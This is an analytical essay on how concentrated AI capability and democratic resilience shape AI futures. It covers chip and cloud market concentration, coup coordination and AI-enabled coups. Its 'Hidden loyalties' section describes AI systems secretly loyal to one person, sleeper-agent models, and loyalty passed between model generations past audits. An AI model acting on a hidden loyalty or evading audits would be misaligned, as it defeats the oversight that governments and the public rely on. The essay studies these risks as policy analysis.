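# Concentrated AI power and democratic institutions as drivers of AI futures

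## What is claimed about concentrated AI power and democratic institutions?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs chips, data centres, trained models and a great deal of money, and a few companies and governments control most of these. Many forecasts of how AI will change society rest on two claims. The concentration claim is that societies become dystopian or fragmented when a few actors control AI. The resilience claim is that strong democratic institutions let societies adapt.

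Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave the concentration claim its popular form at a summit in Geneva in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, he said that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, a select few govern the technology with almost no checks, and ordinary people's rights are the first to suffer under such power. The resilience claim is more often made in reply to the concentration claim. *Extreme power concentration*, by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is mostly a warning, but it concedes that ordinary regulation might be enough to redistribute the gains from automation, because voters, civil society and the press will fight to keep their power, provided they can tell what is going on.

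Both claims are causal, so they are harder to establish than they look. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann points out that saying A caused B implies that B would not have happened without A, unless some other cause took its place. An unhappy society with concentrated AI therefore proves little unless the same society would have fared better if control of AI had been less concentrated. Likewise, if rich countries have both sturdy democracies and good unemployment insurance, wealth may explain both.

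### Four causal links

Capability concentration is the degree to which a few actors control the chips, models, money and access that advanced AI needs. Power concentration is the degree to which a few people can impose decisions on everyone else without any check. The first does not necessarily bring the second, though the two are easily confused. A chipmaker with a near monopoly can charge what it likes, but it can still lose a lawsuit and has to pay taxes and obey export bans.

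The step from capability to power needs its own argument. 80,000 Hours accepts that laws and institutions might contain a few actors who can do most of what gets done in the economy, but describes three ways this could fail. The actors might use AI to seize an institution outright, as discussed in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). They might grow rich enough to bypass institutions, or they might damage other people's ability to understand events and organise against them. According to *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the leading project could hand power back if AI progress became explosive, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. Capability therefore need not lead to lasting domination, but an actor whose restraint is purely voluntary already has unchecked power, at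 least for the moment.

There are arguments for and against expecting power concentration to produce bad outcomes. One argument for expecting them is that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and another is that secure rulers have no continuing reason to serve anyone else. Hadshar gives the historical example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The arguments against are that AI might create enough wealth for a disempowered population to live very well, that rulers certain of their position would have less reason to repress, and that a sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours does not find the hopeful arguments about life under such rulers compelling, but admits that its own specific arguments feel "more brittle" than the intuition that a handful of people should not decide the future.

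The resilience claim holds only if democratic resilience helps a country adapt. Democratic resilience is a democracy's ability to avoid autocratization, a substantial and lasting decline in its democratic qualities, or to stop and reverse it once it has begun. A democracy could keep its courts and elections intact and still fail to help people who lose their work, particularly if AI advances quickly between elections. It would also need state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which some autocracies have plenty of.

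The two drivers also affect each other. Ethan Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, warns that the power of the companies with the largest AI data centres could revive the tainted democracy of America's Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of railway fortunes. Governments can also hold companies back, which is the main reason the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) gives in *Paths to extreme power concentration* for rating takeovers by company leaders alone as fairly unlikely. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, distinguishes formal checks such as law and elections, checks on hard power that exist because many people hold capital and arms, and soft checks such as access to information. Its author finds it obvious that losing one check makes the others easier to erode. If that is right, a forecaster who estimates the chances of high concentration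 and weak institutions separately, then multiplies them, will underestimate how often they occur together.

### Concentration between whom?

"Concentration" can refer to at least four things: how far one country leads the rest, how many developers can train the best models, whether companies and the state can still refuse each other, and how many people inside an organisation must agree before it acts. On the third, Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe a fusion of company and state in which public authority works more and more through privately built systems.

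Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A merger would remove competing companies and tie the project more closely to the US government. Its effect on the American lead over China is unclear, because China might also centralise, and do so more efficiently.

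Whether AI has become more concentrated depends on whether the comparison is between organisations, countries or the people within an organisation. Suppose three American and two Chinese companies each own 20 units of computing power. The American companies merge into one project with 60 units, and China responds by merging its two companies and building 20 more units to reach 60 as well. The largest organisation's share of the total has risen from 20% to 50%, while America's share has fallen from 60% to 50%. If one founder had final say in each American company and the merged project has a nine-member board that decides by majority, control within the organisation has spread from one person to five. Reducing one kind of concentration can also make another more likely. 80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to take power but easier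 for an official to do so.

### Power to do things and power over people

Mann distinguishes distributive power, the capacity to make others do what they would otherwise not do, from collective power, the capacity to get results, which people often have more of together than apart. Mann observes that most real relationships involve both. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but need each other to earn anything. Collective power can grow for everybody at once, as it did in the twentieth century, when rising productivity in farming and industry supported a fourfold increase in world population.

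AI is primarily a source of power to do things, but the worry is that it could also remove a check on leaders. Large undertakings have needed many people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), and those people could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do the work, a leader can act without them, and their refusal no longer stops the project. This concern does not follow where AI instead makes millions of separate people more capable.

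Mann traces power to four sources, each with its own organisations and some independence from the rest. G. William Domhoff defines them in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power belongs to organisations that supply meaning, norms and ritual, and the Catholic Church is the major historical example. Economic power lies in the production and distribution of material goods. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory by making rules and settling disputes. Mann separates military power from the state, unlike many theorists, partly because armies usually remain distinct from other state institutions even under official state control, which makes a military overthrow possible.

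Domhoff compares power to energy in physics because one form can turn into another and none is the basic form. People can use economic power to buy political power, or military power to seize it. But conversion takes work and can fail, and in Mann's view no single source of power can determine the overall shape of a society. Anyone forecasting that an AI company will end up ruling a country should therefore explain how the company's power would become political power, including who would stop obeying the elected government and why.

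### When concentration becomes extreme

Imogen Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, offer the most explicit framework for the worst cases. Following Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even against resistance. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

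1. An actor acquires power through AI. It may have better models than anyone else, through a lead that grows slowly, opens suddenly when AI begins to improve AI, or passes to whoever hacks or seizes the systems. It may control scarce hardware. Or it may simply be better placed to profit from AI that others have too, as a government with a large security apparatus would be.
2. The actor uses this power to disempower most people. The forms that Stead and Hobbs list are political, economic, military and "epistemic and ideological" (control over what people know and believe), which correspond closely to Mann's four sources.
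3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched. A ruler with loyal AI systems no longer depends on generals and senior officials. Citizens lose the leverage that their labour and military service gave them. A self-reinforcing lead in AI can shut out rivals, values built into AI systems can outlast the ruler who chose them, and society may no longer be able to run without the systems.

A government with a security apparatus can concentrate power even when access to AI is fairly equal, so distributing AI capabilities widely does not guarantee safety.

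The framework is useful for identifying dangers, but it cannot be used to test whether concentrated power is harmful, because Stead and Hobbs include severe disempowerment in their definition. An actor with great power who disempowers nobody does not meet the definition. Finding out how often power concentration ends badly requires measuring the power first and the result afterwards.

### Three outcomes and their signs

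A dystopian outcome is a future in which a small group rules without accountability and nobody can realistically remove it. Its signs are courts and legislatures that no longer overturn the rulers' decisions, leaders who leave office only when they choose, and security forces that would function even if most of their human members refused orders. The absence of elections is a poor indicator, because a dystopia could still hold them. In one future imagined in an 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar, voters elect whoever offers the best material rewards, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This society is dystopian by the definition above, even though voters go along with it because they are getting rich.

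A fragmented outcome is a future in which no authority can keep order or coordinate, so conflict, exclusion or disorder persist. A single year of severe riots would not qualify. Signs of fragmentation would probably include laws that officials cannot enforce across much of the territory, armed groups or private firms that provide security to those who can pay, repeated AI-assisted attacks that no agency manages to stop, and agreements that collapse soon after they are signed.

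In an adaptive outcome, people use AI widely, governments and companies manage its harms, and citizens can still change their rulers and rules. Observers could check whether use extends beyond large firms and rich households, whether accidents lead to corrected rules, whether people who lose jobs recover their incomes, and whether governments that lose elections leave office. An autocracy that managed AI's harms very well would still fail the last test, so the resilience claim is partly true by definition. The parts about the use of AI and the management of harm remain open.

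The three leave out some possibilities, including human extinction, rule by AI systems that nobody controls, and a democracy that hardly uses AI.

Forecasts often mention dystopia (too much unchecked authority) together with fragmentation (too little effective authority), but these are opposite failures, and measures against one can bring on the other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how this could happen. Citizens misuse AI for terrorism or mass disinformation, governments respond with intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, and this overreaction locks in a totalitarian regime. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) raises a similar worry about private companies that decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier of AI. The opposite mistake is to spread AI widely and assume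 that order will follow. *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate local actors and step in when things go wrong.

If an analyst counts both fragmentation and dystopia as "bad", a policy that lowers the risk of fragmentation by ten percentage points and raises the risk of dystopia by ten appears to have done nothing. Combining the two also makes the claim about concentration too easy to confirm, since almost any disaster fits the category. On its face, the claim is more plausible for dystopia than for fragmentation. Concentrated AI could lead to dystopia fairly directly, but it would lead to fragmentation only through a further step, such as a scramble for power among rivals who each fear that another is about to win.

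### Combining the drivers

A scenario model is a structured set of possible futures, with or without probabilities, and its drivers are the factors that affect how likely each outcome is. Fernando Borretti's *Possible Futures* (2026) presents a scenario model without probabilities, built from six branching questions. The first is whether AI becomes massively better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. If it does, and if it reliably follows its operators' intent, the next question is how many such systems exist. One leads to a world state, a few lead to power concentration, and many lead to a world he labels "MAD". None of the questions is about the strength of democratic institutions.

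A model that tests both claims needs democratic resilience as its second driver. Its first driver needs to be capability concentration rather than power concentration, because power that nobody can check already implies that institutions have failed. The two drivers give four combinations, where "strong" institutions are those with high democratic resilience.

| | Strong democratic institutions | Weak democratic institutions |
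|---|---|---|
| **High capability concentration** | A few developers dominate AI, but courts, legislatures and voters can still tax them, overrule them or break them up. | The few who control AI also shape who governs, and no remaining body can refuse them. |
| **Low capability concentration** | Many suppliers compete, and elected governments set rules for them and revise the rules that fail. | Capable AI is in many hands, and either nobody can restrain its misuse or local strongmen use it to hold their ground. |

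The concentration claim and the resilience claim both imply that high concentration with weak institutions is dangerous and that low concentration with strong institutions is promising. They disagree about the other two combinations. Where a few companies dominate AI in a robust democracy, the concentration claim predicts trouble and the resilience claim predicts adaptation, so evidence from such places is the most useful for judging which driver matters more. Evidence from places with low concentration and weak institutions is harder to interpret, because they include both failing states and competent autocracies, and only state capacity distinguishes them.

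Societies also move between cells. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the United States of 2029 puts its AI development under an Oversight Council, and a company called Apex AI takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's core systems. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the country's AI computing power under one owner, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked. By 2035, Apex and its merger partner steer every major decision through the advice their systems give. The country has moved from the top left of the table to the top right without a coup or a cancelled election.

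## How concentrated is AI capability, and which way is it moving?

The merger in the 80,000 Hours scenario would have given a single owner 60% of one country's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google, the largest real owner, held about 25% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some parts of the industry are far more concentrated. Only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, whereas about a dozen compete to supply models. Ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated, but no model developer has gained a lasting lead over its rivals.

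### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. If the 40% firm bought the 10% firm, the index would rise from 3,000 to 3,800.

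Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is 3.3 in the four-firm example. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) calculated or collected the index for many stages of AI production. The last column below converts some of these results into the equivalent number of equal-sized firms.

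| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud services | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | Top firm, 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |

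Public debate concentrates on the bottom row, as Akimitsu points out, although the top rows are the ones with monopolies.

### Chips and the materials in them

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It also does most of the packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Estimates of concentration in chip design vary more. Akimitsu attributes about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI, to one firm, while Stanford HAI attributes just over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia. The estimates probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and those chips hardly appear in sales figures.

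Further up the chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so its price matters little. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise adds only 0.9%. But a chipmaker cannot make the chip without the input, and China has already used this leverage by requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so the monopoly does not depend on geology, and Akimitsu argues that other countries could build the refineries if they chose to pay for them.

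These monopolies are spread across several countries. ASML is Dutch, the three memory makers are South Korean and American, and China dominates the refining of several minerals. None of them could build an AI chip alone, and several could stop the others from building one. A very high index at each stage therefore does not mean that anyone controls the whole chain. A state that could carry out every stage itself would be in a much stronger position than any of today's monopolists, even with a smaller share of each market.

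### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it

Türk's claim that five companies own more than 70% of AI computing capacity matches an estimate from Epoch AI, which estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share rose quickly, but the level is not extreme by the standards of competition law. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute only about 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The true figure is somewhat higher because the four differ in size.

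OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so chip ownership doesn't show how much computing power they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. Separately, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10 to 15% of the world's total and that the top developers together probably have less than half. Some of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves other cloud customers.

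Among countries, the United States is far ahead in AI computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that it hosted about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset in March 2025, while China hosted 15%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. The first estimate is based on where supercomputers are located, and its dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity. The second is based on who owns the chips, and it leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

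The clearest trend in the supercomputer data is the shift from public to private ownership. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the largest system at the time, cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million for each of the most expensive government machines. Pilz and colleagues note that companies publish less about their systems than governments do, so officials may find it harder to follow what AI can do.

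Recent data allow a full calculation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for cloud services, the rented computing on which OpenAI and Anthropic depend. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of market share for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX/xAI 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each. The squares of these shares add up to 1,342. Smaller firms hold the other 24%, and even if twelve of them had 2% each, the index would reach only 1,390.

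Amazon, Microsoft and Google now contribute 1,293 points between them, down from 1,410 a year earlier. Most of the drop comes from Google catching up with Amazon rather than from the three companies losing ground to competitors, as their combined share fell only from 62% to 61%. The figures also cover every kind of cloud computing, and AI accounts for only about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The rise in the big companies' share of AI chips is better evidence about AI.

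### Competition between models

Korinek and Vipra (2024) had to revise their account of the AI market in *Concentrating Intelligence* within fourteen months. Their September 2023 draft described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a significant lead and most of the customers. By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced better models than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Anthropic had briefly ranked first that March, and Google briefly took first place from OpenAI in August. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under twenty months. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit.

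Newcomers could also catch up with the leading developers. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though few can afford to.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit how much a leader can charge. In November 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 1,267 on the same user ranking, compared with 1,340 for the leader and 1,186 for the original GPT-4. By the ranking's formula, a 73-point gap means the leader would win about 60% of comparisons with Llama. Anyone with suitable hardware could therefore run a better model than GPT-4, the best one on sale twenty months earlier.

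More recent evidence compares countries rather than developers. Quartz, summarising the 2026 AI Index, reports that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, and that the lead had changed hands repeatedly since early 2025. Akimitsu finds that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models. People who use ChatGPT or Claude directly do not go through OpenRouter, so the figure overstates the Chinese share of all use, perhaps greatly.

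Counts of new models are even less reliable. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while Akimitsu, also using Epoch AI data, lists 68 American and 79 Chinese "frontier" models, so the leading country depends on the list. Akimitsu's concentration index for model releases is near 500 when each developer is counted separately and above 5,000 when developers are grouped by country. This suggests that releases are spread across many companies but concentrated in two countries, though the latest country figure rests on only 23 models.

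It is easier to compete in models than in hardware because models are easier to copy. Researchers take what they know to new employers, customers can switch supplier in an afternoon, and published weights cost almost nothing to duplicate. A new developer can also rent the same chips as its rivals, so it needs money but not its own supply chain. However, this leaves all the competitors dependent on the same few suppliers. A cloud company that also trains models has an obvious motive to use its control over computing power to keep rivals out, which economists call foreclosure.

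### Why scale favours a few firms

Competition has survived so far despite strong economies of scale. The journal version of *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) attributes these to the high fixed cost of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. A developer with 10 million customers must charge each of them $120 to cover its costs in the first year, while one with 100 million must charge only $30. The larger firm can therefore set a price at which the smaller one would lose money. AI also has economies of scope, because one model can write code, answer customers and summarise contracts without a separate training run for each.

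Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Few organisations can raise this much, and those that can tend to have good models already. Pilz and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which investment pays for better infrastructure, which produces more capable systems, which attract users and further investment.

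Users may also improve the product by supplying data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates several competing firms that each gain from their users' data. When this feedback is strong enough, the market becomes a monopoly. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not how strong the feedback is in reality. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI had by far the most users and its rivals still caught up, which is evidence against a very strong effect.

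Scale has not produced a monopoly partly because models go out of date quickly. The leader has to pay the fixed cost again for every generation, and investors have been willing to pay it for several challengers at once, though they could stop. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports growing fears of an AI bubble and a fall of more than 11% in the Nasdaq index since early October. A crash would probably leave fewer developers, because some depend on investors, while Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising.

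### Would faster AI research widen a lead?

AI that speeds up AI research could make a developer's lead more valuable without making it last longer. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another when it builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, it makes twelve months' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes six and arrives at the same model. The gap in capability has doubled, but the rival is still six months behind because it now works at double speed too.

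This assumes the two have equal resources and learn nothing from each other. A leader that used its better models to earn more money and buy up scarce chips could also extend its lead as measured in time. A rival that copied the leader's methods, or paid to use its model, could shorten it. Chips matter because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a company with ten times as many automated researchers could not run ten times as many experiments on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

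### Restricted access

A rival can use the leader's model only if the leader allows it. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 45 were available only through an interface to the developer's servers. The developer of such a model can watch what customers do with it, raise the price or cut them off. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95.

Some models are never released to the public, and only the developer or selected partners can use them. Market shares do not capture this separate form of concentration, since a model without customers has no share. A market could have ten equal suppliers and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,000 while one of the ten keeps a far better model for its own use. If that model speeds up research, only its developer benefits. Developers may have sound safety reasons for holding a model back, but doing so still concentrates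 capability.

### Revenue, capital and control

AI revenue is less concentrated in OpenAI than it was in 2023. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), or about $68 billion at an annual rate. A Reuters source put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion in October (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has not confirmed that figure, so it is too early to say that Anthropic earns more.

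Capital is much more concentrated by country. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to AI Index figures reported by Quartz. The comparison understates Chinese spending because it excludes state funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list its shares. WGCU reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including about $26 billion from private placements with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Many more people can now own part of a leading AI company, some through index-tracking funds rather than by choosing its shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

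The listing spread ownership much more than control, which remains with a small number of founders and trustees. The public offering covered only about 7% of the company's outstanding shares, and Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than the entire offering. The seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, but The Tech Portal reports that a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders are exposed to the company's profits and losses but cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

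The deal also shows how poorly market shares describe this industry. Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Nvidia and TSMC have invested in a company that has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The HHI treats them all as independent firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attempts to record such ties, using links between about 9,700 organisations extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The researchers look in particular for cycles, in which one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. The map omits private deals and is most detailed around the large model developers, but it could show that two apparent rivals depend on the same backer.

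### Measures for a scenario model

The best single measure for a scenario model is probably the share of AI computing power that the few largest developers can use, because computing power is hard to replace and the measure covers work on unreleased models. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power use are a starting point, but they cover only five American developers and have wide margins of error. A modeller should also include the time it takes for an open-weight model to match the best private one. A developer with half the world's chips has less of an advantage if everyone can download an equivalent of its best model a few months later.

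National shares and control inside each developer need separate variables because, as in the earlier merger example, they can move differently from the largest developer's share. The HHI for cloud revenue or model use is less suitable because it could stay low while one company privately developed far more capable AI than its rivals. Chokepoints are better treated as possible shocks, such as an export ban, than averaged into an overall score.

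None of these measures shows who holds political power. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI chips, but the Chinese state's authority over its citizens does not depend on that share.

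## How could a few people use AI to take or keep control of a state?

Anyone who wants to take over a government or hold on to one needs the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and clerks, who could refuse, stall or change sides. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many cooperating people. Such coups are still hypothetical, but rulers already use AI to stay in power, and their experience gives some evidence about which people it can replace.

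### Why a coup needs many people

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. He drew on interviews with participants in Ghanaian coup attempts and on data about coups around the world. Officers may have views about who should govern, but they badly want to avoid ending up on the losing side or fighting other soldiers. Plotters therefore succeed when they convince the rest of the army that they have already won.

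Suppose that backing a successful coup is worth 1 to a military commander and backing a failed one is worth −4, because he would face prison or death. Standing by a government that falls is worth −1, and standing by one that survives is worth 0. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, while staying loyal is worth −*p*. Joining is better only if *p* is above two thirds. The coup therefore succeeds if every commander expects it to, because they all join, and fails if they all expect it to fail, because nobody joins.

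Civilian officials can refuse too. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned within a year.

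Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* extends the point to all political power. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to advanced AI, but he writes in his own name. He warns that autonomous systems may soon remove this check on the use of force, and that citizens could lose economic leverage if states got their revenue from data centres instead of people's work.

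### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at the work needed to seize power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and persuasion. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have hardware that performs about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the hardware could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion human workers around the clock. This range spans a factor of ten thousand, so it supports little more than the conclusion that the workforce could be very large.

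A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but the developer of an AI system decides during training whose instructions it will follow. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders that soldiers would have refused.

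Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to obey leaders unconditionally by default, because systems in government and the armed forces will attract scrutiny. They give several reasons why that scrutiny might fail. Leaders benefit from obedient systems even if they aren't planning a coup, and they already have the authority to push for them. Emergencies leave less time for debate. Correct behaviour is also hard to define, because leaders do have legitimate authority. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, a military robot that always obeys the president is dangerous, but an army can't rely on one that stops working during every legal dispute.

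Automation could help a coup succeed well before it replaces a whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. A few automated units could do the same without defeating the remaining soldiers, if those soldiers expect to lose. In the example above, suppose each human commander thinks a coup has a 50% chance of success, so nobody joins. If a few automated units certain to take part raise that estimate to 70%, every commander's best choice is to join.

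The same technology could also make an army harder to misuse. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders could not be threatened or bribed into following them, as soldiers can. But in a human army, thousands of people judge orders for themselves, and some will probably refuse an outrageous order, whereas identical copies of one AI system will tend to obey or refuse together. Much more therefore depends on a single decision about how to train the system, and on who makes it.

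### Hidden loyalties

The public and the army might insist on AI that follows the law but receive AI with a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues describe such AI as appearing to serve the institution that uses it while advancing another person's interests. They distinguish this from a simple backdoor, which makes a system misbehave in response to a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue its hidden aim flexibly, much as a human spy does.

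They consider the head of a leading AI project the most likely culprit, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also be responsible. The danger grows once AI does most of the work of building AI. A chief executive could have one generation of systems make the next secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until a government bought the systems for its army. No human engineer would have to take part, so none would have the chance to refuse or report it.

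Current evidence shows only that the idea is possible. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues describe the deception that developers can currently train into models as basic and easy to discover. Training a model to deceive also takes a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably notice.

Detection methods will improve, but outside auditors could still miss a more sophisticated hidden loyalty because they may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or no access to the training data. Repeated audits would help if they were independent. If three generations of a system each went through an audit with a 50% chance of finding the loyalty, it would survive all three only one time in eight. Protection would be far weaker if the first compromised system helped design the later audits.

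### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group could also gain power by keeping the most capable AI for itself, even if no army or ministry used it. Without such AI, a plot needs strategists, lawyers and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. If AI could do their work, fewer people would need to know about the plot. And if nobody else had AI as good, opponents would have trouble working out what the group was doing.

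Davidson and colleagues also consider backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the constraints on his own office without a conventional coup. AI could help such a leader plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weak points in a constitution. The result might be as hard to undo as a coup, but there might be no single moment when the army or the courts clearly had to choose a side.

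The risk is much greater if one project is far ahead of the others, which is not the case today. Davidson and colleagues believe a serious risk would remain with several equally capable companies, because each company's executives could still demand sole use of its best systems on grounds of security or productivity. Exclusive access would also make the other dangers worse. A chief executive with the only first-rate research AI could give AI systems a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect, and a head of state could get better advice on how to bring obedient AI into the armed forces.

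Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If five suppliers each provided a fifth of an automated army, someone who secretly made one supplier's systems loyal to them would control only that fifth. But a fifth could be enough if the rest of the army did not intervene. Using several suppliers therefore works best if the other systems will defend the lawful government, and if somebody has decided beforehand how those systems should identify it.

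The report makes a strong case that sufficiently advanced AI would make coups easier, including in established democracies, but it does not show how likely they are. All the dangers it describes require AI far more capable than what existed when the report was published in April 2025. The loyalty problems also require governments or armies to give such AI important roles. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They think countermeasures could reduce the risk to a very low level if work on them began at once.

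### One author's estimate of the odds

nonplus has tried to put numbers on the danger. In estimates that Forethought's newsletter carried on 26 November 2026, the author gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

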